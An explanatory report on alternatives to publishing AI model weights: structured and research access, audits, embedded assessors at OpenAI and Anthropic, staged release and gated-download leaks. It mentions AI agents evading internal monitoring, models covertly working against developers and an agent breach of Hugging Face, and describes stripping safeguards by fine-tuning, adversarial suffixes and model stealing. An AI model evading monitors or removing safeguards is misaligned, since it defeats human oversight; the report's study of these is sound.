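# Alternatives to Releasing AI Model Weights: Research Access, Staged Release and Benefit Sharing

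## What GovAI proposed in place of releasing weights

A trained AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model turns inputs, such as questions, into useful outputs. Anyone who has the weights, suitable hardware and a modest amount of code can run the model. A company can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access to the model over the internet, or it can publish them for anyone to download. Models with published weights are called open-weight models. People often call them open source too, but as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), many of these releases leave out the training data or the full code, both of which a fully open model includes.

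Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders check the model, build on it and use it without asking the company, but the company can never take the weights back. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) weighed this trade-off in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a report led by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers could pursue many of the benefits of openness by other means.

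### What a holder of weights can do

Most businesses that build on a closed model use it through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers. The most limited form is black-box access, in which the customer sees only inputs and outputs. The developer can log every request, limit how many are sent, filter inputs and outputs, change the model, and close the account of anyone who breaks the rules.

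None of that applies to a person who has the weights. They can run the model on their own machines, so that patients' records or a bank's files never leave the building. They have what researchers call white-box access, which lets them look inside the model as it runs and trace which internal activity goes with which behaviour. They can also change its behaviour by training it further on examples they choose, which is called fine-tuning. Some companies offer fine-tuning through an API, but there the company can inspect the examples and set the limits. A person with the weights can also give a copy to somebody else.

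Hardware is the main limit on who can run models with released weights. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train, while the processors to run it rented for about $4 an hour. The biggest open-weight models of 2026 are harder to run. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect misuse of those models to come mostly from well-resourced actors. However, one such actor can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else.

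### From fully closed to fully open

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Irene Solaiman (2023) sorted the options, from secrecy to full publication, into six levels. Solaiman works at Hugging Face, which hosts models for download.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a public announcement | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Larger versions or wider access, step by step | OpenAI's language model GPT-2 |
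| Hosted | A web page or chat window | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Queries from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other parts such as training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

As access becomes more open, outsiders can audit and study a model more easily, but the developer finds it harder to control the risks. Some levels can be combined, so they do not form a strict order. Staged release is a timetable that a developer can use with any of the other forms of access. A developer can also choose whether to offer a hosted service, an API or a download to the whole public or only to people it has approved. A gated download gives approved recipients their own copy of the weights, and Solaiman warned that a developer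 cannot fully monitor whether they pass it on. Who benefits depends on more than the level of access. *Beyond Release* (2025), a sequel to the gradient, treats resourcing, usability and utility as separate conditions of access. A laboratory without suitable processors, for example, gains little from a download.

### The argument for trying other routes first

Seger and colleagues wrote about models that match or surpass people over a broad range of cognitive tasks. They feared that such a model might help a non-expert make a biological weapon or help an attacker bring down critical infrastructure. Their argument starts from the point that a release cannot be undone. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can repair it or switch the model off, but if the weights are public, a repaired version protects only the people who install it. Unlike ordinary software updates, safety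 fixes often remove abilities, so users who want those abilities have a reason to refuse the fix.

Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Some safeguards are filters in the surrounding code, and a user of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its filter by deleting one line. Others come from training the model to refuse certain requests, and further training can undo this refusal training. Access to weights can also help people attack closed models. Researchers used open-weight models to compute strings of characters that, when added to a forbidden request, made closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude comply too.

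Fine-tuning can also give a model dangerous abilities that it lacked on release, so tests done at release cannot establish what the model will be able to do a year later, after others have modified it. Adding abilities takes more work than removing safeguards, because the attacker needs suitable training data, computing power and skill.

These premises have held up. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), which Seger co-authored, reports that the best tamper-resistant training failed after several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when people other than its inventors attacked it. Filtering hazardous material out of the data before training works better, and some models trained this way resist thousands of steps. However, the paper notes that such an attack may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

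Publishing ordinary software usually helps defenders as well as attackers, because attackers would find many of the bugs anyway and programmers can fix them quickly and send the fix to everyone. Advocates of openness can make the same argument for AI. Seger and colleagues, following earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, doubted that it carries over, though they called this conclusion tentative. Nobody understands the inside of a large model well enough to repair it cleanly, and repairs tend to be partial and spread slowly.

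A developer should therefore first assess the risks, including what others could turn the model into. It should then say which goal it wants openness to serve, and look for a less risky way to achieve it before publishing anything.

### Three goals and their substitutes

**Outside evaluation.** Open release lets a large and varied public look for faults. Seger and colleagues thought that reporting channels and rewards could largely replace this for simple bugs. Harder safety problems call for deeper access, because some behaviours appear only after fine-tuning. For these they proposed privileged access for independent auditors, either by gated download or through a "research API", a more flexible interface for approved researchers which Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager have worked out in detail. They also proposed a standing community of professional red-teamers (people who attack a model to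 find its weaknesses), staged release, and bounties for members of the public who report new failures. There was little evidence that bounties work. OpenAI had tried one for ChatGPT, with $20,000 of API credit as prizes, and received more than 1,500 entries but learned little that its own testers had not already found. Seger and colleagues also recognised that a company free to choose its auditors may choose friendly ones.

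Seger and colleagues proposed different ways to speed up beneficial progress, depending on the kind of progress. Openness helps most with integration, meaning new uses of a model inside other products. As alternatives, they suggested plugins, which connect a model to other services and which the developer can review before launch, and gated downloads for builders whose identity and plans the developer has checked. For safety research and work on more capable models, they proposed research APIs, privileged access and formal collaborations, and they suggested encouraging progress further with large prizes for safety breakthroughs and a fixed share of company profits. They worried that researchers could only study questions the developer permits, so they wanted a body with several kinds of members, perhaps a public body, to decide who gets access.

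GovAI conceded that its alternative ways of promoting progress "do not necessarily cover all losses from not open-sourcing". In 2023 the research API was still only a hope. GovAI took some comfort from the view that interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, was then too immature for the largest models anyway, but that reason will no longer hold if the field matures.

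**Distributed control.** Many people want open weights so that a few companies don't decide what AI becomes. Seger and colleagues replied that openness lets more people help develop AI and, to a degree, use it and profit from it, but does little to give the general public a say in how companies and governments run it. For that, they proposed citizens' assemblies, oversight boards with members chosen by the public, company charters that include public benefit as well as profit, and regulation by democratic governments. To share profits, they mentioned taxation and a "windfall clause", under which a company promises in advance to give away extraordinary gains.

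These proposals substitute for releasing weights in a weaker sense than an audit does. A citizens' assembly may give a teacher in Nairobi some influence over what a company's model refuses to discuss, but it does not give her a model she can change herself. Whether she has lost anything depends on which of the two she wanted, so GovAI told developers to clarify the goal first.

GovAI thought that open release had brought substantial net benefits up to 2023, and it did not claim that any existing model was too risky to publish. It declined to predict how risky the next generation of models would be, but thought it prudent for developers to assume that those models could pose extreme risks.

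### Structured access

Several of the substitutes rest on an idea from the year before. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both information, which people can read, copy and pass on, and a tool, which can write the end of an essay or sort social media posts by political topic. The debate about what AI laboratories should publish had concerned which information to share and which to withhold. Shevlane proposed that developers let people use the tool without giving them the information, much as a keycard admits its holder to certain rooms of a building.

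Such an arrangement needs two kinds of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3, for example, allowed customers to extract keywords from a text, forbade spam, and left social media posts to case-by-case review. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. Developers can enforce both far more easily when the model stays on their own computers.

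Withholding part of the information works badly by comparison, because any amount that allows the good uses also allows the bad ones. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because they feared offensive output. The model was unusable until a user found replacement code online, after which the user could do anything with it. For a similar reason, Shevlane did not count the staged release of GPT-2 as structured access. The smaller versions released first were weaker at harmful and harmless tasks alike, and people could freely modify them.

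Structured access can still let outside researchers study a model's internal activity. A researcher could send the developer an analysis program, and the developer could run it and return the results. Shevlane also imagined a shared platform that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who may do what with them.

An obvious objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in developers' hands. Shevlane answered that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, and that free distribution does not spread power in the way people suppose. A person who downloads a model can use it freely but has no say over how others use it. Making a tool available to everyone also does not always help the weak most. Employees, for example, cannot use workplace surveillance software on their boss. This is a good argument against equating the freedom to download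 a model with democratic control over it, but a weaker defence of structured access in practice, because the company sets the terms when no outside body does.

### The marginal-risk test

The best-known opposing framework came from 25 researchers at Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere, with co-authors from Meta and Mozilla's AI company, which both favour open release. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) named five properties that set open-weight models apart. More people can get them, and users can customise them further and run them locally. Developers can neither withdraw them nor monitor their use. These last two properties are GovAI's premises, and nobody in this dispute denies them.

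Kapoor and colleagues derived several benefits from these properties. Users, and not only the developer, can decide what a model may say. Companies can adapt models to confidential data. Scientists can study behaviour that a closed model's safety filters would suppress. They can also repeat an experiment on the same model years later, which they cannot do when a company retires the version they used. Outsiders can scrutinise models more deeply, and competition grows among firms that build on them. Kapoor and colleagues qualified most of these benefits, noting that some research needs the training data as well as the weights, and that open weights do not make the market for AI chips less concentrated.

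On the side of risk, they asked how much danger open models add to what exists without them. They called this marginal risk and proposed six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
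5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The test does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models can produce pictures of a specific person, take far less skill to use than Photoshop and run on a phone. They found low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They based the second finding on the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

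They then graded seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete, including the GovAI paper for its treatment of cyberattacks. They found that it gave no evidence that open models had contributed to malware attacks, and made no comparison with web search or with closed models whose safeguards users had broken. They added that an assessment can be incomplete without being wrong. The gap is partly because Seger and colleagues were writing about models that did not yet exist, so past incidents could not have settled their question.

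### Which comparison should decide

Suppose a developer has a model that explains a hazardous laboratory procedure, and two rival open-weight models already explain it about as well. Publishing the weights would add almost nothing to what is already available, but the developer would still give up the logs, the filters and the ability to shut the service down that it would have if it kept the model behind an API. Kapoor and colleagues rely on the comparison with available models, while Seger and colleagues rely on the comparison with API access.

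Each side takes account of the other's comparison. Seger and colleagues listed "counterfactual possession", the chance that an attacker would get the knowledge anyway, among the factors that determine how much harm publication does. Kapoor and colleagues allowed a restricted API release as a baseline, provided that the assessor examines how well its safeguards work. An earlier policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), had listed closed models alongside older technologies such as search engines as points of comparison, and had stressed that adversarial attacks defeat the safeguards of closed models too.

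The two groups disagree mainly about what to do while evidence is poor. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to default to the alternatives if they find a significant threat and no benefit large enough to outweigh it. Kapoor and colleagues wanted policymakers to consider further intervention only once research had shown a marginal risk large enough to warrant concern. Seger and colleagues examined what benefits openness adds beyond those that safer routes can deliver, but they compared its dangers with those of existing tools less carefully. Kapoor and colleagues focused on that comparison of dangers and examined the added benefits less carefully. They acknowledged that their test cannot weigh benefits against risks and so is not a complete method for deciding on a release.

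The marginal test has since become the more widely accepted of the two. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records a high-level consensus that governments and developers should use it to judge openness. Its weakness is that the baseline changes as models are released. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company can freely publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release, which lowers the marginal risk of the second company releasing its own. Each release in a series may therefore pass the test while the total risk rises. Tse and colleagues, who address this danger directly, use both comparisons. They compare a model with those already available to determine how much testing it needs before release. If the remaining risk is tolerable only with safeguards in place, they recommend much the same alternatives as GovAI did: staged release, structured access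 for vetted researchers and auditors, gated access for particular uses, or an API while the developer decides whether to release the weights.

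## Access for researchers and auditors

An API built for customers supports some kinds of research well but cannot support others. Researchers comparing models on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, need little more than the models' outputs, though it helps to see the probability a model gave to each possible next word and to know whether the company has added filters or hidden instructions. Alignment research, which aims to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, often requires fine-tuning the model and comparing it with the version from before safety training. Interpretability researchers need to change a model's internal activity as well as record it, to tell whether the activity causes a behaviour or merely accompanies it. Studying how an ability forms requires the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save at intervals during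 training.

Any of these researchers may also need the model to stay the same. In March 2023 OpenAI told users of its code-writing model Codex that it would withdraw the model in a few days. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) wrote in *OpenAI's Policies Hinder Reproducible Research on Language Models* that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex. After protests OpenAI kept the model available to researchers, but it had no obligation to do so.

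### What a research API would offer

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager tried to determine the minimum access each kind of safety research requires. They classified the forms of access, analysed how often published safety studies had relied on each, and interviewed researchers about what mattered most to their work. Poor access often limited the research, and needs varied greatly between fields.

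Their research API would let researchers see the probabilities behind a model's output and choose how the model uses them to pick words. Researchers could fine-tune the model, at least on examples of the answers they want, and keep using a version after the company replaces it. They could also compare related models that differ in one respect, such as size or the amount of fine-tuning, and the company would tell them more about the model they were querying. Some of these features have reached ordinary customers. By 2025, OpenAI's API offered dated versions, fine-tuning for some models and, for some, the probabilities of up to twenty candidates for the next word or word fragment.

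Internal activity is harder to get. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model internally separates true statements from false ones. She collects 2,000 statements, half of them false, and runs each through the model. The model processes text in a series of layers, and at any layer its state at the last word is a list of numbers, *h*. In a model with 70 billion weights, *h* may have about 8,000 entries. She then fits a simple classifier, which researchers call a linear probe:

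*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the statement is true, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting finds the coefficients *w* and the offset *b* that best separate the two groups. If the probe also sorts statements not used in the fitting, the layer carries information that distinguishes the two groups. To test whether the model uses this information, she adds a multiple of *w* to *h* during a run and checks whether the answers change.

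| | Ordinary API | Research API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she record *h*? | No | Yes, at layers the company opens | Yes, at every layer |
| Can she change *h*? | No | If the company allows it | Yes |
| Who must agree? | The company, through its terms of service | The company, for the person and the project | Nobody, if the licence allows research |
| Who can repeat the work? | Nobody, since the experiment is impossible | Approved researchers, while the version lasts | Anyone with the hardware |

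With an ordinary API she could only classify the model's written answers, which is a different experiment. The data she needs comes to only about 32 megabytes (2,000 lists of 8,000 two-byte numbers), but companies have a security reason to hesitate to share it. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one layer of two small OpenAI models through the public API for under $20. A cautious company could run the probe itself and return only *w* and the accuracy, much as Shevlane suggested. That would be enough for this experiment, but she would have to ask again if she noticed something odd and wanted to look at another layer.

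### Remote access to open models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) already lets researchers run experiments on the internals of open models remotely. It is led from Northeastern University with funding from the US National Science Foundation. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A researcher writes an experiment in Python, marking which internal values to read or change. The NNsight software turns these instructions into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF's computers, which carry out the operations while the model runs and return the values the researcher asked to keep. Many users share one loaded copy of a model, so a small group can work on a model with hundreds of billions of weights without owning the processors to run it.

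As far as is known, NDIF hosts only models whose weights are already public, so it spares researchers the cost of hardware but doesn't give them access to closed models. Still, it weakens the claim that a research API would be technically infeasible, because a company could run similar software on its own machines, though it would still have to guard against theft.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which the National Science Foundation launched with other agencies and companies in January 2024, offers American researchers computing time, data sets and donated access to commercial models. OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and effects on society. Credits let researchers make more queries but do not expand the kinds of information a query can return. The computing time is more useful for interpretability research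 because researchers can use it to run open models.

### Research that needs the whole training process

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, publishes fully open models because some research questions concern training itself. In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released 16 models, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, trained on public data in the same order, with 154 checkpoints for each. They tested whether a model is more likely to memorise a passage that appears early or late in training, and found that the order made little difference. Such a study requires knowing exactly what data the model had been trained on at each point, which researchers can't learn from a research API for a finished model or from its weights alone.

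Other experiments change how a model is trained. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and trained models from scratch, to test whether later tampering could restore the missing knowledge. Such experiments cannot be run with access only to an existing model. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI likewise argued in August 2026 that researchers need more than open weights.

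Fully open models are also limited by their size. Findings from Pythia, whose largest model has 12 billion weights, may not hold for a model many times larger. Studying Pythia also cannot show whether a particular company's training rewarded its model for deceiving people. An auditor therefore has to examine the model the company uses, even though scientists can often study a more convenient one.

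### Why auditors want more than outputs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper audits. An auditor with black-box access can report the failures she finds, but not finding others is weak evidence that none exist. With white-box access, she can search for failures more efficiently, look for their causes, and fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that its safety training has hidden. The paper also covers "outside-the-box" access to documentation, data, code and internal test results, which help an auditor decide where to look.

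Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that giving auditors this access need not spread the weights, because auditors can work under a legal agreement, through a remote interface or in a secure room at the company, without ever holding a copy. They also wanted auditors to state what access they had, since a clean result means little without that information.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested part of this argument in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Using models from which researchers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge, they compared five attacks that changed only the input with six that altered the model's internal activity or weights. The success of the second group predicted how well other input attacks would work, and tended to overestimate it. Fine-tuning restored the supposedly removed knowledge within 16 steps, while an auditor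 who could only type questions might have concluded that it was gone. The experiments covered small open-weight models and one family of safeguards, so they support the claim about hidden abilities better than they support the whole case for white-box audits.

Access can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects to the practice of giving outsiders only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then, a misaligned model could already have done serious harm while the company was using it internally. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Models may recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret.

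### Account bans and the safe harbor proposal

Most outside researchers have no agreement with the company whose model they study. They use ordinary accounts, under terms that forbid the harmful outputs they are trying to document. Midjourney repeatedly banned the film artist Reid Southen, who was showing that its image generator reproduced scenes from well-known films. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that some researchers held back from testing or publishing because they feared suspension or a lawsuit. It describes the companies' own researcher programmes as a poor substitute for independent access, because they had little money, drew on a narrow group and let the company choose the researchers.

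Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to researchers. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue people who do good-faith safety research and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbor, protects these researchers' accounts from suspension. A company cannot easily tell a researcher from an attacker by their queries, so Longpre's group suggested that universities or the NAIRR pilot could vouch for applicants, or that companies could offer a transparent way to appeal suspensions.

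Companies have adopted parts of this. Several had already protected people who report conventional security holes, and some now pay people who find ways around a model's safeguards. These bounties often come with conditions. OpenAI's 2025 bounty offered $25,000 for defeating GPT-5's biology safeguards, but OpenAI selected the participants and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI research. It protects researchers only when they test systems from companies that have adopted it.

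### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Embedded assessors now get the deepest access, and an earlier exercise at OpenAI showed that they can find gaps in how a company monitors its AI. Two researchers, one from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. It also reports that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

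In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July, Anthropic promised to bring in evaluators and give them access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September, and ten days later OpenAI published its principles for outside assessment. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that assessors would test safeguards with "grey box" access, between black-box and white-box, and that companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

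The pilot followed on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations.

| Organisation | What it is to assess | Time and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing tests missed | METR sets priorities within that run; a second study, of monitoring, has preliminary agreement |
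| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task) | Six weeks from early December; a public report |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing models' internal activity | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment. Its staff can read a model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and can study at least one model that only OpenAI uses. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access, sees the report in advance and may ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, although Apollo Research located some of the worst risks in internal use. The full findings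 go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce will tell the public which requests OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research has similar rights. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain its limits publicly as essential to the pilot.

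Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable to "employee-like" access.

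OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily and with credible partners, but judged that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

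By early December one of the partners, Apollo Research, was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the "initial access" OpenAI had intended and said that talks were continuing (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Apollo had planned to examine four claims, including that models had not attempted subversion during internal use. Records from one part of one model's training could not establish that claim.

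Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Outside readers still see only part of what the team sees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

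### Permission and duty

Seger and colleagues warned of "independence by permissions", in which outsiders work freely only within limits the company sets. Michael Wagner used almost the same phrase in *Science* in 2023, after serving as independent observer of a study of the 2020 US election that academics conducted with Meta.

The warning applies to the embedded pilots because permission affects which questions an assessor can pursue and how much of the evidence readers can check. Assessors can still criticize their hosts. In October 2026 METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report and called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* relied on the same arrangement. Companies shared internal models and raw chains of thought, then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The right to report refusals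 is a safeguard because it lets readers discount a reassuring conclusion, but they still won't know what the assessor would have found.

European rules require companies to grant some of these permissions. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, it calls for independent outside evaluation before release, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. After release, signatories must give a suitable number of evaluators free access to the most capable version, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules. This comes close to the safe harbor that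 Longpre and colleagues wanted, although the company still chooses the evaluators. The AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

The American commitments are looser. Under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Unless someone sets such standards first, each company will negotiate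 those terms with its auditor.

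## Staged release and sharing weights with selected partners

Embedded assessors examine a model that stays with its developer, while staged release and gated downloads give other people part or all of the model. Each of these two methods relies on an assumption that can fail. In a staged release, the developer must learn something at each step and still be able to stop, and in a gated download, recipients must not share their copies.

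### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt in fluent English for several paragraphs. It came in four sizes. OpenAI worried that people would use the largest for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published only the smallest at first and released the others over the next nine months.

| Date in 2019 | Size published | What came with it |
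|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights | A paper and sample texts |
| May | 355 million | Access to the larger versions for selected partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | A six-month report and a model legal agreement for sharing weights |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Software for detecting GPT-2's text |

Four universities and institutes worked with OpenAI on the larger versions. Cornell University tested how readily people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned the model on extremist writing. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the model's output after fine-tuning, and the University of Oregon looked for bias.

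OpenAI published its findings in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) and in its November announcement. Readers in Cornell's study gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. OpenAI said this small difference made it more willing to publish the largest version. Its detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone. Middlebury's work showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

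Critics thought OpenAI's caution did more harm than good. Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia and Caltech, accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing attempts to reproduce its results. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, published their own model the size of the largest GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They argued that others could do the same, and that defenders needed such a model to learn to detect the text it generates.

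GPT-2 is a weak test of staged release. The lack of misuse could mean that the delay worked, or that few people wanted to misuse the model. OpenAI never found a reason to stop the release, so nobody learned whether it would have. Stopping after August would not have kept a model as large as the full GPT-2 from the public, because Gokaslan and Cohen had already released one. A developer also learns little from smaller versions about abilities that appear only in larger ones.

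### Leaks from gated downloads

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It considered applications for access case by case from academic researchers, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories. The licence prohibited commercial use. On 3 March, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights through a file-sharing network.

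Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. On 13 March a Stanford group described Alpaca, a chatbot it had fine-tuned from the 7-billion-parameter version for less than $600. Meta sent takedown notices but kept its application process. In June the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to criticise the release, and the following month Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone who accepted its licence. The episode is better evidence of how well an application process controls access to weights than of how dangerous their release is, because the leaked models were weaker than the best chatbots then available to the public.

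A later leak came from a customer. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. He said the copy carried a watermark, which did not prevent the leak.

Vetting can exclude recipients with false identities, implausible projects or poor computer security. The weights can still leak if an employee is careless, a recipient later decides to share them, or someone steals them from an honest recipient, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of copies. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with 10 recipients and 63% with 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

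Fingerprinting gives each recipient a slightly different copy, so that the developer can tell which one leaked. Yusuke Uchida and colleagues described a basic method in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The developer keeps a secret table of random numbers, *X*, and reads a string of bits from the weights *w* of one layer:

*b*ⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ *X*ⱼᵢ*w*ᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

During training, a small extra penalty pushes each sum towards the sign the developer wants. Twenty bits are enough to give about a million copies different labels, and embedding them in millions of weights hardly affects performance. In tests on image-recognition networks, the mark survived fine-tuning and the removal of 65% of the weights.

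Such a mark can deter a recipient who fears a lawsuit, and a developer can use it to identify whom to stop supplying, but it doesn't stop the leaked copy from working. If a thief broke into a university's computers, the mark would identify only the university. Two recipients could also collude by averaging their copies, which tends to blur the bits that differ, so developers need longer codes designed to survive this.

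### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In a newer arrangement, the developer stages access to the model but keeps the weights on its own servers, so partners have no copy to leak. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Through Project Glasswing, launched on 7 April 2026, it let chosen defenders use the model to find flaws in important software. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic later extended access to 150 more organisations.

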